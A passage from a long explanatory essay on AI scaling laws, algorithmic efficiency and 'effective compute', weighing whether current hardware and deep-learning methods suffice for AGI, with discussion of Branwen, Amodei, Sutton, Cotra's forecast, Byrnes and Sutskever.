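- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99
- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 (after rounding)

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two models took about the same compute to train, and Chinchilla performed better. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended enlarging the model faster than the dataset, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same pace. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) describes this disagreement. Developers had spent two years building models too big for their data, even though the curves they relied on looked clean.

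### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen's essay draws a much larger conclusion from these curves. The strong form of his scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He attributed a weak form to the DeepMind of 2020, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithms for each part of a mind, but each part will then scale. Someone who holds the weak form may still think deep learning is enough, but not that today's design is enough.

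Branwen's argument for the strong form follows a model through training. At first it guesses characters at random, and its prediction error is 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. Always getting "he" and "she" right, instead of guessing, lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People score around 0.7 bits. He thinks the remaining gap contains nearly everything we call intelligence, such as knowing that ice cream freezes in a freezer or that a character who died ten sentences ago can't speak.

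He also explains why a network would learn a rule instead of memorising examples. A table of sums is easier to learn than addition, but the table grows with every new sum, while the rule stays the same size. With enough varied sums in the data, the rule becomes the more compact way to predict them.

Branwen admits that this argument alone never convinced him. It reminded him of universal algorithms that solve intelligence in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could learn tasks from a few examples in its prompt, even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

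He says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, and asks what a further 30% reduction would bring. But his figure for GPT-2, 3.32, is in bits, while his figure for GPT-3 is in natural-log units. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only about a quarter. This correction helps his case, because a thousandfold increase over GPT-3 would then lower the loss by about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

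In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen reported that the scaling curves still had not bent. His biggest mistake there was expecting companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He also expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by images designed to deceive them, but noted in 2025 that nobody had shown this yet.

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

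Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached a similar view in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks clever new techniques matter little compared with seven things:

1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data, which must cover a broad range.
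4. The length of training.
5. An objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal.
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range.
7. Conditioning, which also helps to keep training stable.

He discussed the last two together, as ways to let the compute flow smoothly through the network.

The hypothesis is therefore much stronger than the claim that the hardware is enough. A company with unlimited compute but only a library of chess games would meet the first condition and fail the third. Amodei recalls that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalise well to other writing, whereas GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, did. The hypothesis is also stronger than deep-learning sufficiency, which would still be true if deep networks needed several brilliant new techniques to reach AGI.

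Amodei says the same scaling now appears in reinforcement learning. Companies started with maths competitions, moved on to programming, and are adding many other tasks. He expects this breadth to produce general skill, as it did with text. He gives a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt is about wars and other disruptions, and the rest is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. It is unclear how to supply the objective on his list for these tasks. He is nearly certain that models will manage them anyway, because he already sees skills carry over from tasks a program can check to ones it can't.

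### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. In his account, researchers put their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method and far more computation.

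Only some of Sutton's examples involve deep learning. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical models from before the deep learning era beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, and both are far broader than deep networks. McCarthy had thought Deep Blue's need for so much computation was a sign that its designers were missing something, but Sutton treats its victory as evidence that they were right to rely on computation.

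Sutton's bitter lesson supports a research strategy rather than a particular learning algorithm. An advocate of LLMs can argue that they follow the lesson because they combine a simple objective with a vast amount of compute. A critic can answer that human text is itself a store of human knowledge, and that a system that learned from its own experience would follow the lesson better. Sutton himself is a critic of LLMs. His essay is a good argument against building AGI out of handwritten rules, but gives no reason to prefer deep learning to an undiscovered algorithm that also improves with compute.

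### Will the loss keep falling?

Several steps separate a falling curve from AGI. The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, reconstructed the enthusiasts' argument like this:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data.
2. This could continue until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
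4. Models gain ability fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter at a scale people can reach.

He accepted everything except the claim about speed.

The evidence that loss keeps falling has grown stronger since then. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its private collection. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) concludes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has not levelled off.

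This is good evidence against the view that progress in prediction had stopped, but it doesn't directly confirm a scaling law. The graph shows loss against date, and OpenAI could have lowered the loss with more compute, better data or better training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved the models as much as 12 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as 3.7 times the compute. A law fitted to 2019 data would therefore have given wrong predictions for models trained on 2025 data.

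Researchers can misestimate a scaling curve even for one method and one dataset. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. In its own experiments, however, even models with a few million weights followed regular scaling laws when carefully tuned, though the paper still advises caution in extrapolating from them.

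The value of E is especially uncertain. In theory, it is the loss of the best possible predictor, which no amount of data or extra weights can lower (*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, 2026). Researchers estimate it by extending a curve. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) makes the general point that a fitted irreducible error is not a measurement of the true one. In *Predict before you train*, which studied models of particle collisions, any irreducible error from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the results almost equally well. A language model's loss could level off because the text had no more patterns to learn or because the network could not learn the ones that were left. Only the second would count against deep learning, and the curve alone would not show which had happened.

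### Scaling reinforcement learning

Models are no longer trained only to predict, so pretraining loss doesn't reflect all gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining loss was about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

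When Patel interviewed Amodei, he remarked that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. In fact Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly using maths problems. They measured R, the share of unseen problems that a model solves, as training compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

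R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 61%, and B is 1. It scores 45.5% at C_mid, about 58% with ten times as much compute, and about 61% with a hundred times as much, so the second tenfold increase adds less than three points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They found that different training recipes have different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also did better. Each ceiling is specific to a model, dataset and recipe, so reaching one does not show that deep learning cannot improve further.

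Other developers describe a trend closer to a straight line. Amodei says that scores rise by a steady amount each time training compute is multiplied by a constant, and Microsoft AI (2026) designed its reinforcement learning to produce gains of this kind over many thousands of steps. These descriptions are compatible with an S-shaped curve, because the middle of such a curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale. Scores could therefore climb steadily over a limited range and still level off further on.

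Outside language, Zheng and colleagues trained networks to play two video games and predicted their relative strength fairly well at 10 to 100 times the compute used to fit the scaling law. In one of the games, Craftax, their largest run reached 54% of the maximum score, while the previous best was 20.6%. But over part of the range, a smaller network overtook a larger one. At that stage the networks were learning to enter a dungeon and giving up fighting, so the larger network's extra capacity may have helped little. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law covers every task in reinforcement learning.

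### Does lower loss bring new abilities?

In 2021, the main reason to think so was that GPT-3 seemed much more capable than GPT-2. nostalgebraist thought the tests were too poor to show this. Researchers usually tested GPT-3 by putting between 10 and 100 worked examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. On most of the tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller whose weights researchers had adjusted for each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the tests showed, or a huge increase in size had added very little.

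The effect of the examples in the prompt was also hard to interpret. Another researcher, janus, found that GPT-3 often failed to translate French because it hadn't recognised the request, and might write another French sentence instead. Examples made the task clear to a model that could already translate. So a larger model might have scored higher because it was better at the task, or only because it was better at recognising what the tester wanted.

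After reading tens of thousands of samples, nostalgebraist concluded that larger models made the same senseless mistakes as smaller ones, but less often. In one of GPT-3's plot summaries, for example, Dumbledore dies and is later alive in the hospital wing. Nostalgebraist expected future models to be useful, but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, wasn't already.

janus replied that making the same mistakes less often can produce new abilities. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it:

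- 90% success per step: 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003%
- 99% success per step: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- 99.9% success per step: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The success rate per step improves smoothly, but the whole task goes from practically impossible to fairly reliable. nostalgebraist found this argument useful but asked why the quality of ordinary writing, which also takes many steps, improves so gradually. He answered that each step in writing is easy even for small models, and that an odd word doesn't always ruin the text. The effect is large only when a task's success rate per step is passing through the right range. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them, and neither assumption is quite true of models that check their work.

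Nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of the draft by the time he published it. He had written that abilities almost never appear suddenly, then added a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, showed sudden gains on some tasks at around 100 billion weights. He was also wrong to expect little to come of abstract reasoning in LLMs, since their successors now prove difficult mathematical conjectures. But those successors were also trained with reinforcement learning, so, as with Yudkowsky's guess about GPT, they don't show that lower loss alone would have been enough.

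### Do the abilities add up to general intelligence?

Branwen asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted text as well as a person. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on next-token prediction and found that even small language models, which were plainly not AGIs, beat them. A model can get a low average loss by being slightly better than people at thousands of routine predictions while failing at the rare ones that take real thought. Branwen could answer that those rare predictions are what remains to be learned, and that the loss can't reach its floor until a model gets them right. That is a reason to expect general ability at the floor, but it doesn't show how close to the floor a model has to get.

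The compute needed for AGI depends heavily on the loss at which it arrives. Under OpenAI's 2020 formula, a loss of 1.24 takes about a thousand times GPT-3's compute, but a loss of 1.0 takes nearly 100,000 times. If AGI arrived somewhere between these two values, the compute it needs would be uncertain by a factor of about a hundred. nostalgebraist considered an even worse case, in which most of the important abilities are in the last tiny fraction of the loss, so deep learning would be enough for AGI in principle but useless in practice.

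Reinforcement learning aims at abilities more directly, but its gains may be narrow. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The training often made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries, which suggests that training favoured some strategies at the expense of others. But on one planning task, Qwen's success rate rose both on the first try, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and within 1,024 tries, from 34% to 51%.

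Amodei would answer that 48,000 maths problems, like the fiction GPT-1 was trained on, are too narrow for us to expect general skill to result. That is plausible, and GPT-2, which he uses as a comparison, is a real precedent. But his answer makes generality depend on the breadth of the training tasks, and nobody has published a law that relates breadth to ability on entirely new kinds of work.

### Why a scaling law can't rank deep learning against unknown methods

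A scaling law describes one family of methods on one kind of data. If the curve continues, and if someone can say which loss or score corresponds to AGI, the law gives an estimate of C_deep, the least compute with which deep learning could reach AGI. It can't be used to estimate C_any, the least compute with which an algorithm of any kind could do so. Similarly, someone who searches an alphabetical list from the top can measure her progress exactly without learning how long a binary search would take.

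Under the scaling law, halving GPT-3's loss would take nearly two million times the compute, but this doesn't show that AGI itself would require a huge amount of compute. The figure applies to the models OpenAI trained and the text it used. A different learner might improve faster as compute grows, or might reach general intelligence without being especially good at predicting text.

A small experiment is weak evidence for an alternative to deep learning. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning methods that looked better with little compute ended up worse with a lot. Results on a laptop may therefore not show whether a new algorithm would beat deep networks in a data centre. To compare them, researchers would have to run both at several scales, which they can't do if the alternative hasn't been discovered yet.

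## Can a better algorithm be counted as extra computing power?

Developers keep improving their methods as well as adding compute. Forecasters usually convert each improvement into an equivalent increase in compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, they treat it as a tripling of compute. They use the term "effective compute" for the actual compute multiplied by this factor.

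In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) asked how much more compute it would have taken to match the systems of 2018 by scaling up those of 2012 with more data, more weights and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in that time. Hernandez and Brown estimated that methods had also become 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold.

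This accounting can make a missing algorithm look like missing compute. Suppose AGI would take 10³³ FLOP with the methods of 2020, and developers have at most 10²⁷, a millionth of that. They could close the gap with a million times as much hardware, or with a method a million times as efficient, in which case the hardware they already had was sufficient.

A new idea can lower the compute that the best known method needs to reach AGI. It doesn't change C_any or C_deep, the least compute with which any algorithm or any deep-learning system, respectively, could reach AGI, because these minimums already take every possible method into account. Growth in effective compute therefore combines growth in hardware with progress in finding methods. Counting better algorithms as extra compute also assumes that the old method could reach AGI with enough compute. If the methods of 2020 could never reach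 AGI, the requirement in 2020 terms is infinite, however fast effective compute grows.

### When is the multiplier constant?

Suppose the errors of two methods, measured above the same floor, are aC^(−α) for method A and bC^(−β) for method B. They are equal when

C_A = (a/b)^(1/α) × C_B^(β/α)

Dividing by C_B gives the multiplier, the number of times more compute that A needs:

C_A/C_B = (a/b)^(1/α) × C_B^(β/α − 1)

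If the exponents are equal, the multiplier does not depend on C_B. For example, if both are 0.06 and A's error is 10% higher than B's at any given budget, A needs 1.1^(1/0.06) ≈ 4.9 times as much compute to match B's error. Error falls slowly as compute increases, so a small difference in error corresponds to a large difference in compute.

Suppose α is 0.06 and β is 0.09, and compute is measured in units of the budget at which the two methods tie. The multiplier is then the square root of C_B. With 100 units, B does as well as the other method would with 10 times as much compute, and with a million units the multiplier is 1,000. With a hundredth of a unit, B is the worse method, so someone who tested it only at that size would probably abandon it.

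There may also be no multiplier. If A's error levels off above the error B reaches, no amount of compute will let A match B.

### LSTMs and transformers

Before transformers, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads a text one token at a time and has to keep whatever it will need later in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can access every earlier token in its context.

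In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as the transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving through the whole context of 1,024 tokens. The paper compared networks with the same number of weights rather than the same compute, so the result doesn't show how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer.

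Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the two by compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and about 29 million weights, and fitted these curves to the loss above a floor of 1.9:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

Putting these values into the formula gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer.

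| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for equal loss (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²² | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ (the estimate for GPT-6 Astra) | 2.6 × 10³² | 280,000 |

Only the first row is close to the experiments, whose largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. The last row extends the curves by ten orders of magnitude and only illustrates how quickly the multiplier can grow. The multiplier may even be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens, which is hardly long enough for the weakness that Kaplan and colleagues found to matter. But Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap.

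### How fast have methods improved?

Hernandez and Brown made the first well-known measurement of algorithmic efficiency in deep learning. They trained a series of image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network behind the breakthrough of 2012, and counted the FLOP each one took. By 2019 the best needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. The result is sensitive to details such as how long AlexNet was trained. It had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

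In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly language models came to need less compute for a given performance. The compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. But their model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that this assumption could have distorted the result badly, perhaps making progress look as much as nine times too fast.

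*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and compares it with training compute and release date. It assumes that a given increase in compute raises the score by the same amount for every algorithm (equal exponents), and attributes the remaining improvement to better algorithms. The method therefore can't detect an algorithmic improvement that helps more at larger scale.

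Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much each had added to training efficiency. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at small scale, although multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7. They then extended their curves to a typical large budget of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Most of it came from the transformer (352-fold) and the better balance between model size and data that followed Chinchilla (3.7-fold). At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

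So much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from using one old idea with more and more compute. But the exact numbers depend heavily on the exponents. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter could make the 3,360-fold total as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000, even if the curves still fit at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The measured rate also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only some parts of the network process each token. The developer's methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* doubts that this advantage stays twofold, citing estimates of 7-fold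 and 20-fold gains at larger budgets, but the measured rate would still depend on the baseline.

Much of the measured gain isn't algorithmic in the ordinary sense. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* objects to using "algorithmic progress" for every gain that growth in compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han's experiments support this objection, since better data improved their small models far more than better training recipes did. Epoch AI gives another reason for doubt. Its best guess is that efficiency now grows tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released six years earlier, even though the two don't look very different as algorithms.

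| Source | What was compared | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, at the budgets of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small language models and their data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
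| Epoch AI | Best guess for all current training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

### The correction to Cotra's forecast

Cotra's biological anchors forecast assumed that better algorithms would lower the compute needed for transformative AI every year. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, whereas later estimates put the figure at about 200%, a tripling.

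Her main source was Hernandez and Brown, whose result implies efficiency gains of nearly 70% a year. She deliberately chose a lower rate because image classification had a clear benchmark that many researchers could work on directly, while nobody could yet measure progress on training a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other main part. Alexander thinks the source misled her because matching AlexNet had become easy, with little room for improvement, while methods at the frontier were improving much faster.

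The error matters because growth compounds. By Alexander's figures, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A ten-billionfold increase would take 18 years at the expected rate and under 10 at the actual rate. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would shorten the 18 years to about 11. The 2030 forecast that Alexander mentions comes from putting the newer rates into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which had originally given 2043. Davidson's model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research.

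The 200% figure may not be quite the right replacement, though. Cotra needed to know how much methods would improve on those of 2020, which already included the transformer. The figure from Ho and colleagues covers the years since 2012, so it includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If the gains depend on scale, they would also slow without growing budgets. A forecaster who assumes a halt in chip production but keeps the tripling from algorithms would then overestimate progress.

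Cotra treated steady improvement in algorithms as a multiplier on computing power, but considered separately the chance of a breakthrough that takes a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Her 30% covered only steady improvement.

### Can enough hardware replace any idea?

Some forecasters think that compute and better algorithms can mostly substitute for each other. On this view, the machine learning of 2013 could do more or less anything today's systems can, given vastly more compute and a lot of adjustment. If that is true, it is hard to say that deep learning lacks an algorithm for AGI, because poor results could come from a weak method or from too little compute, and no one can tell which until someone tries the method with far more compute. Alexander adds that progress since 2020 has been measurable as a multiple of compute.

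Yudkowsky expected the opposite. Alexander compares the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind to the invention of the aeroplane, which people could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. Hernandez and Brown similarly say of their own measurements that if the comparison goes back far enough, the alternative to a modern method is brute-force search, and the multiplier becomes an astronomical number that may mean very little.

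For parity, the rule about odd and even numbers of 1s, the multiplier exists, but nobody could ever supply that much computing power. With 1,000 bits, Gaussian elimination takes about 10⁹ steps, while the theoretical minimum for noisy gradient descent on full averages is about 10³⁰, a ratio of 10²¹. With 2,000 bits, the ratio is about 10⁵⁰. Counting Gaussian elimination as "10⁵⁰ times as much compute" is arithmetically correct, but it would be misleading to say that someone without it lacks hardware.

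Deep learning has milder examples. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of better model designs was to make large computing budgets usable at all. As networks and computer clusters grow, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and many innovations remove such obstacles. A developer with the old design could not have got the same results just by using more computing power. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can cut the small model's training compute thirtyfold or more, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't give a developer abilities beyond those of its largest models.

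The trade-off view describes progress in deep learning since 2012 fairly well. But the measurements can't show that it holds in general, because each compares methods that can reach the same level of performance. If a new method could do something the old one could not do with any amount of computing power, there would be no common level at which to compare them, and the advance would not appear in the data.

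Even when extra hardware can't replace an algorithm, it can help people find it. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without discovering the transformer. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, which researchers would find hard to miss. But they would see that advantage only if someone tried the idea at a large enough scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones in small experiments and do better only with budgets that few researchers have.

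## Who thinks the hardware is enough but today's methods are not?

Scaling laws and efficiency measurements can't rule out a much better algorithm that nobody has tried. Several well-known researchers think such an algorithm exists and that today's methods will fall short of AGI, but they disagree about what has to change. Some expect AGI to need a learning algorithm quite unlike a deep network. Others would keep deep networks but change how they learn, or combine them with programs that manipulate symbols. Not all of these researchers say that existing hardware is enough.

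### Byrnes and the cortex

Steven Byrnes is the clearest example of someone who thinks the hardware is enough but today's methods are not. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says LLMs will never become AGI, even with images and video, more reinforcement learning or better software around them. He thinks they will never conceive of a business, found it and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Groups of people do this without guidance from smarter beings, and he expects an AGI to do the same.

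He isn't predicting that LLMs will stop improving. In June 2026 he said he regretted using the word "plateau" and compared LLMs to chess engines, which get stronger with every version but aren't going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others that matter more.

His argument that a better algorithm exists starts from the cortex:

1. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, with a similar structure repeated about 100 million times, and it starts out untrained.
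2. The brain's whole design fits in a small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah.
3. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the theories contradict one another. Anyone with a complete and correct theory could turn it into a program that sees, talks and founds companies, but the existing simulations are toys.
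4. So there is at least one general learning algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform can apply the rest of the argument to the whole brain. The conclusion is hard to deny, but it concerns only what some algorithm can do. Even if an undiscovered algorithm exists, LLMs could still reach AGI by another route. Byrnes believes they can't, but says in the essay that he won't defend that belief.

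Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm would need a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one RTX 4090 at top speed could perform in about a year. It is nearly 400,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Such a low number depends on Byrnes's estimates of the brain's computing power, because the existence of the cortex doesn't justify it. At his upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the brain would perform about 25 times as much computation over a twenty-year upbringing, so he must also be counting on a shorter upbringing, or on savings from running the brain's algorithm directly instead of imitating neurons.

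Byrnes gives one of his reasons for rejecting LLMs in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He imagines training an LLM on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it would fail on hard questions that go beyond the books. A reader must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. An LLM has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of such steps for each token. It can write notes, but its weights don't change, so it has to make sense of the textbooks and notes again at the next token. A student's brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she can read the same sentences easily.

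One critic replied that notes do get around the limit, because the model can write a conclusion from its last layer into the notes and its first layers can use it at the next token. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write the explanations it can use most easily. The critic also doubted that AI needs to learn anything as deep as linear algebra during use, since its training already covers so much. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. Even if he is right about the result, his argument counts against models whose weights stay fixed during use, not against deep learning as a whole. A deep network that kept adjusting its weights would avoid the problem.

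Byrnes hasn't softened his position in response to the past year's progress. In December 2026, he again described the brain's algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (Byrnes 2026, *My AGI safety research*).

### lsusr and Cannell on missing knowledge

The blogger lsusr published a similar view in 2021, in *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, partly prompted by one of Byrnes's essays. lsusr predicted that neural networks like those of the time, however large, would never match people in every field outside robotics, because they need too much data. The brain's algorithm would make much better use of extra data. Once its mathematics became public, it would be running at scale within ten years, and within another ten a start-up could afford to run it at a superhuman level. (Most writers would call this a hardware overhang, and lsusr agreed that the title was confusing.)

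The sequel, *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, argues for this view by elimination. People might have failed to build superintelligence because they lack data, hardware, the ability to write such complicated software, or some theoretical insight. lsusr thinks they have enough data, because the internet holds more than a human genome and a lifetime of experience combined. lsusr also doubts that the software is too complicated, on the gut instinct that a handful of papers like Einstein's of 1905 could probably describe the brain's core algorithm. The remaining possible explanations are a lack of hardware and a lack of insight.

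lsusr's reason for dismissing hardware is that more of it would not bring existing algorithms to human level. But this doesn't show that the hardware is enough for a better algorithm, which might also need more than anyone has. lsusr does give a separate estimate, of more than 50%, that a start-up could build superintelligence on whatever processors are on the shelf once someone finds the algorithm. When a reader asked how likely the five original predictions were, lsusr answered only "at least 10%".

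Another reader gave a 95% chance that existing networks would fall short. The same reader gave far less than a 1% chance that the brain's algorithm would become so cheap to run, because neurons have many more connections than transistors do. Someone can therefore think that both today's methods and the hardware are inadequate.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physical limits of brains and computers, has said that the main obstacle to AGI is knowledge of algorithms. In 2022 he estimated that one graphics card could do roughly as much arithmetic as a brain but had about a thousandth of the memory, so he thought a neural network the size of a brain would need about 1,000 cards. Together, those cards could do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies of the network at human speed. Byrnes thinks one card would probably be enough, because he thinks the brain stores much less useful information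 than Cannell assumes.

Cannell also thinks the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency, so he expects AGI to resemble it. One critic objected that chips can use methods that take too many steps for slow neurons. A program that has to calculate a sine in two clock cycles needs a huge table of stored answers, but with 200 cycles it can work out the answer with almost no memory. Because neurons are so slow, the brain may be like the program with two cycles. If so, a method with many quick steps could need much less memory and total work than the brain does.

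Unlike Byrnes, Cannell expects the missing knowledge to go into a large artificial neural network. He doesn't clearly reject deep learning, and his view is compatible with both sufficiency claims.

### Sutskever: big computers, missing principle

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field is returning to research, "just with big computers". He doubts another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

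Sutskever thinks today's methods lack a principle of learning that would let models generalise as reliably as people do. He accepts that people owe much of their skill at sight and movement to evolution, since animals have needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. But people also become good at mathematics and programming, which their distant ancestors never did. He concludes that people may simply have a better way of learning, and that their existence proves one is possible.

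This is close to Byrnes's argument, but Sutskever expects to find the principle within deep learning. When Patel said it might be hard for a network to judge whether a half-finished line of reasoning was promising, Sutskever accused him of lacking faith and said there was "nothing deep learning can't do". So he rejects the claim that today's methods only need more scale, but not the claim that deep learning is sufficient.

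His claim about hardware is also weaker than it first appears. AlexNet used two graphics processors. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors from 2017, which he equates to about two of today's. He says researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but too little compute to test them at a convincing scale, and that researchers now have enough.

But these examples concern the compute needed to show that an idea works, and developers later used vastly more to turn the transformer into GPT-6 Astra. Sutskever agrees that much more compute helps in building the best possible system. He also allows that neurons may compute more than people think, which would make things harder. So he is confident that researchers have enough compute to look for the missing principle, but he takes no position on whether they have enough for AGI.

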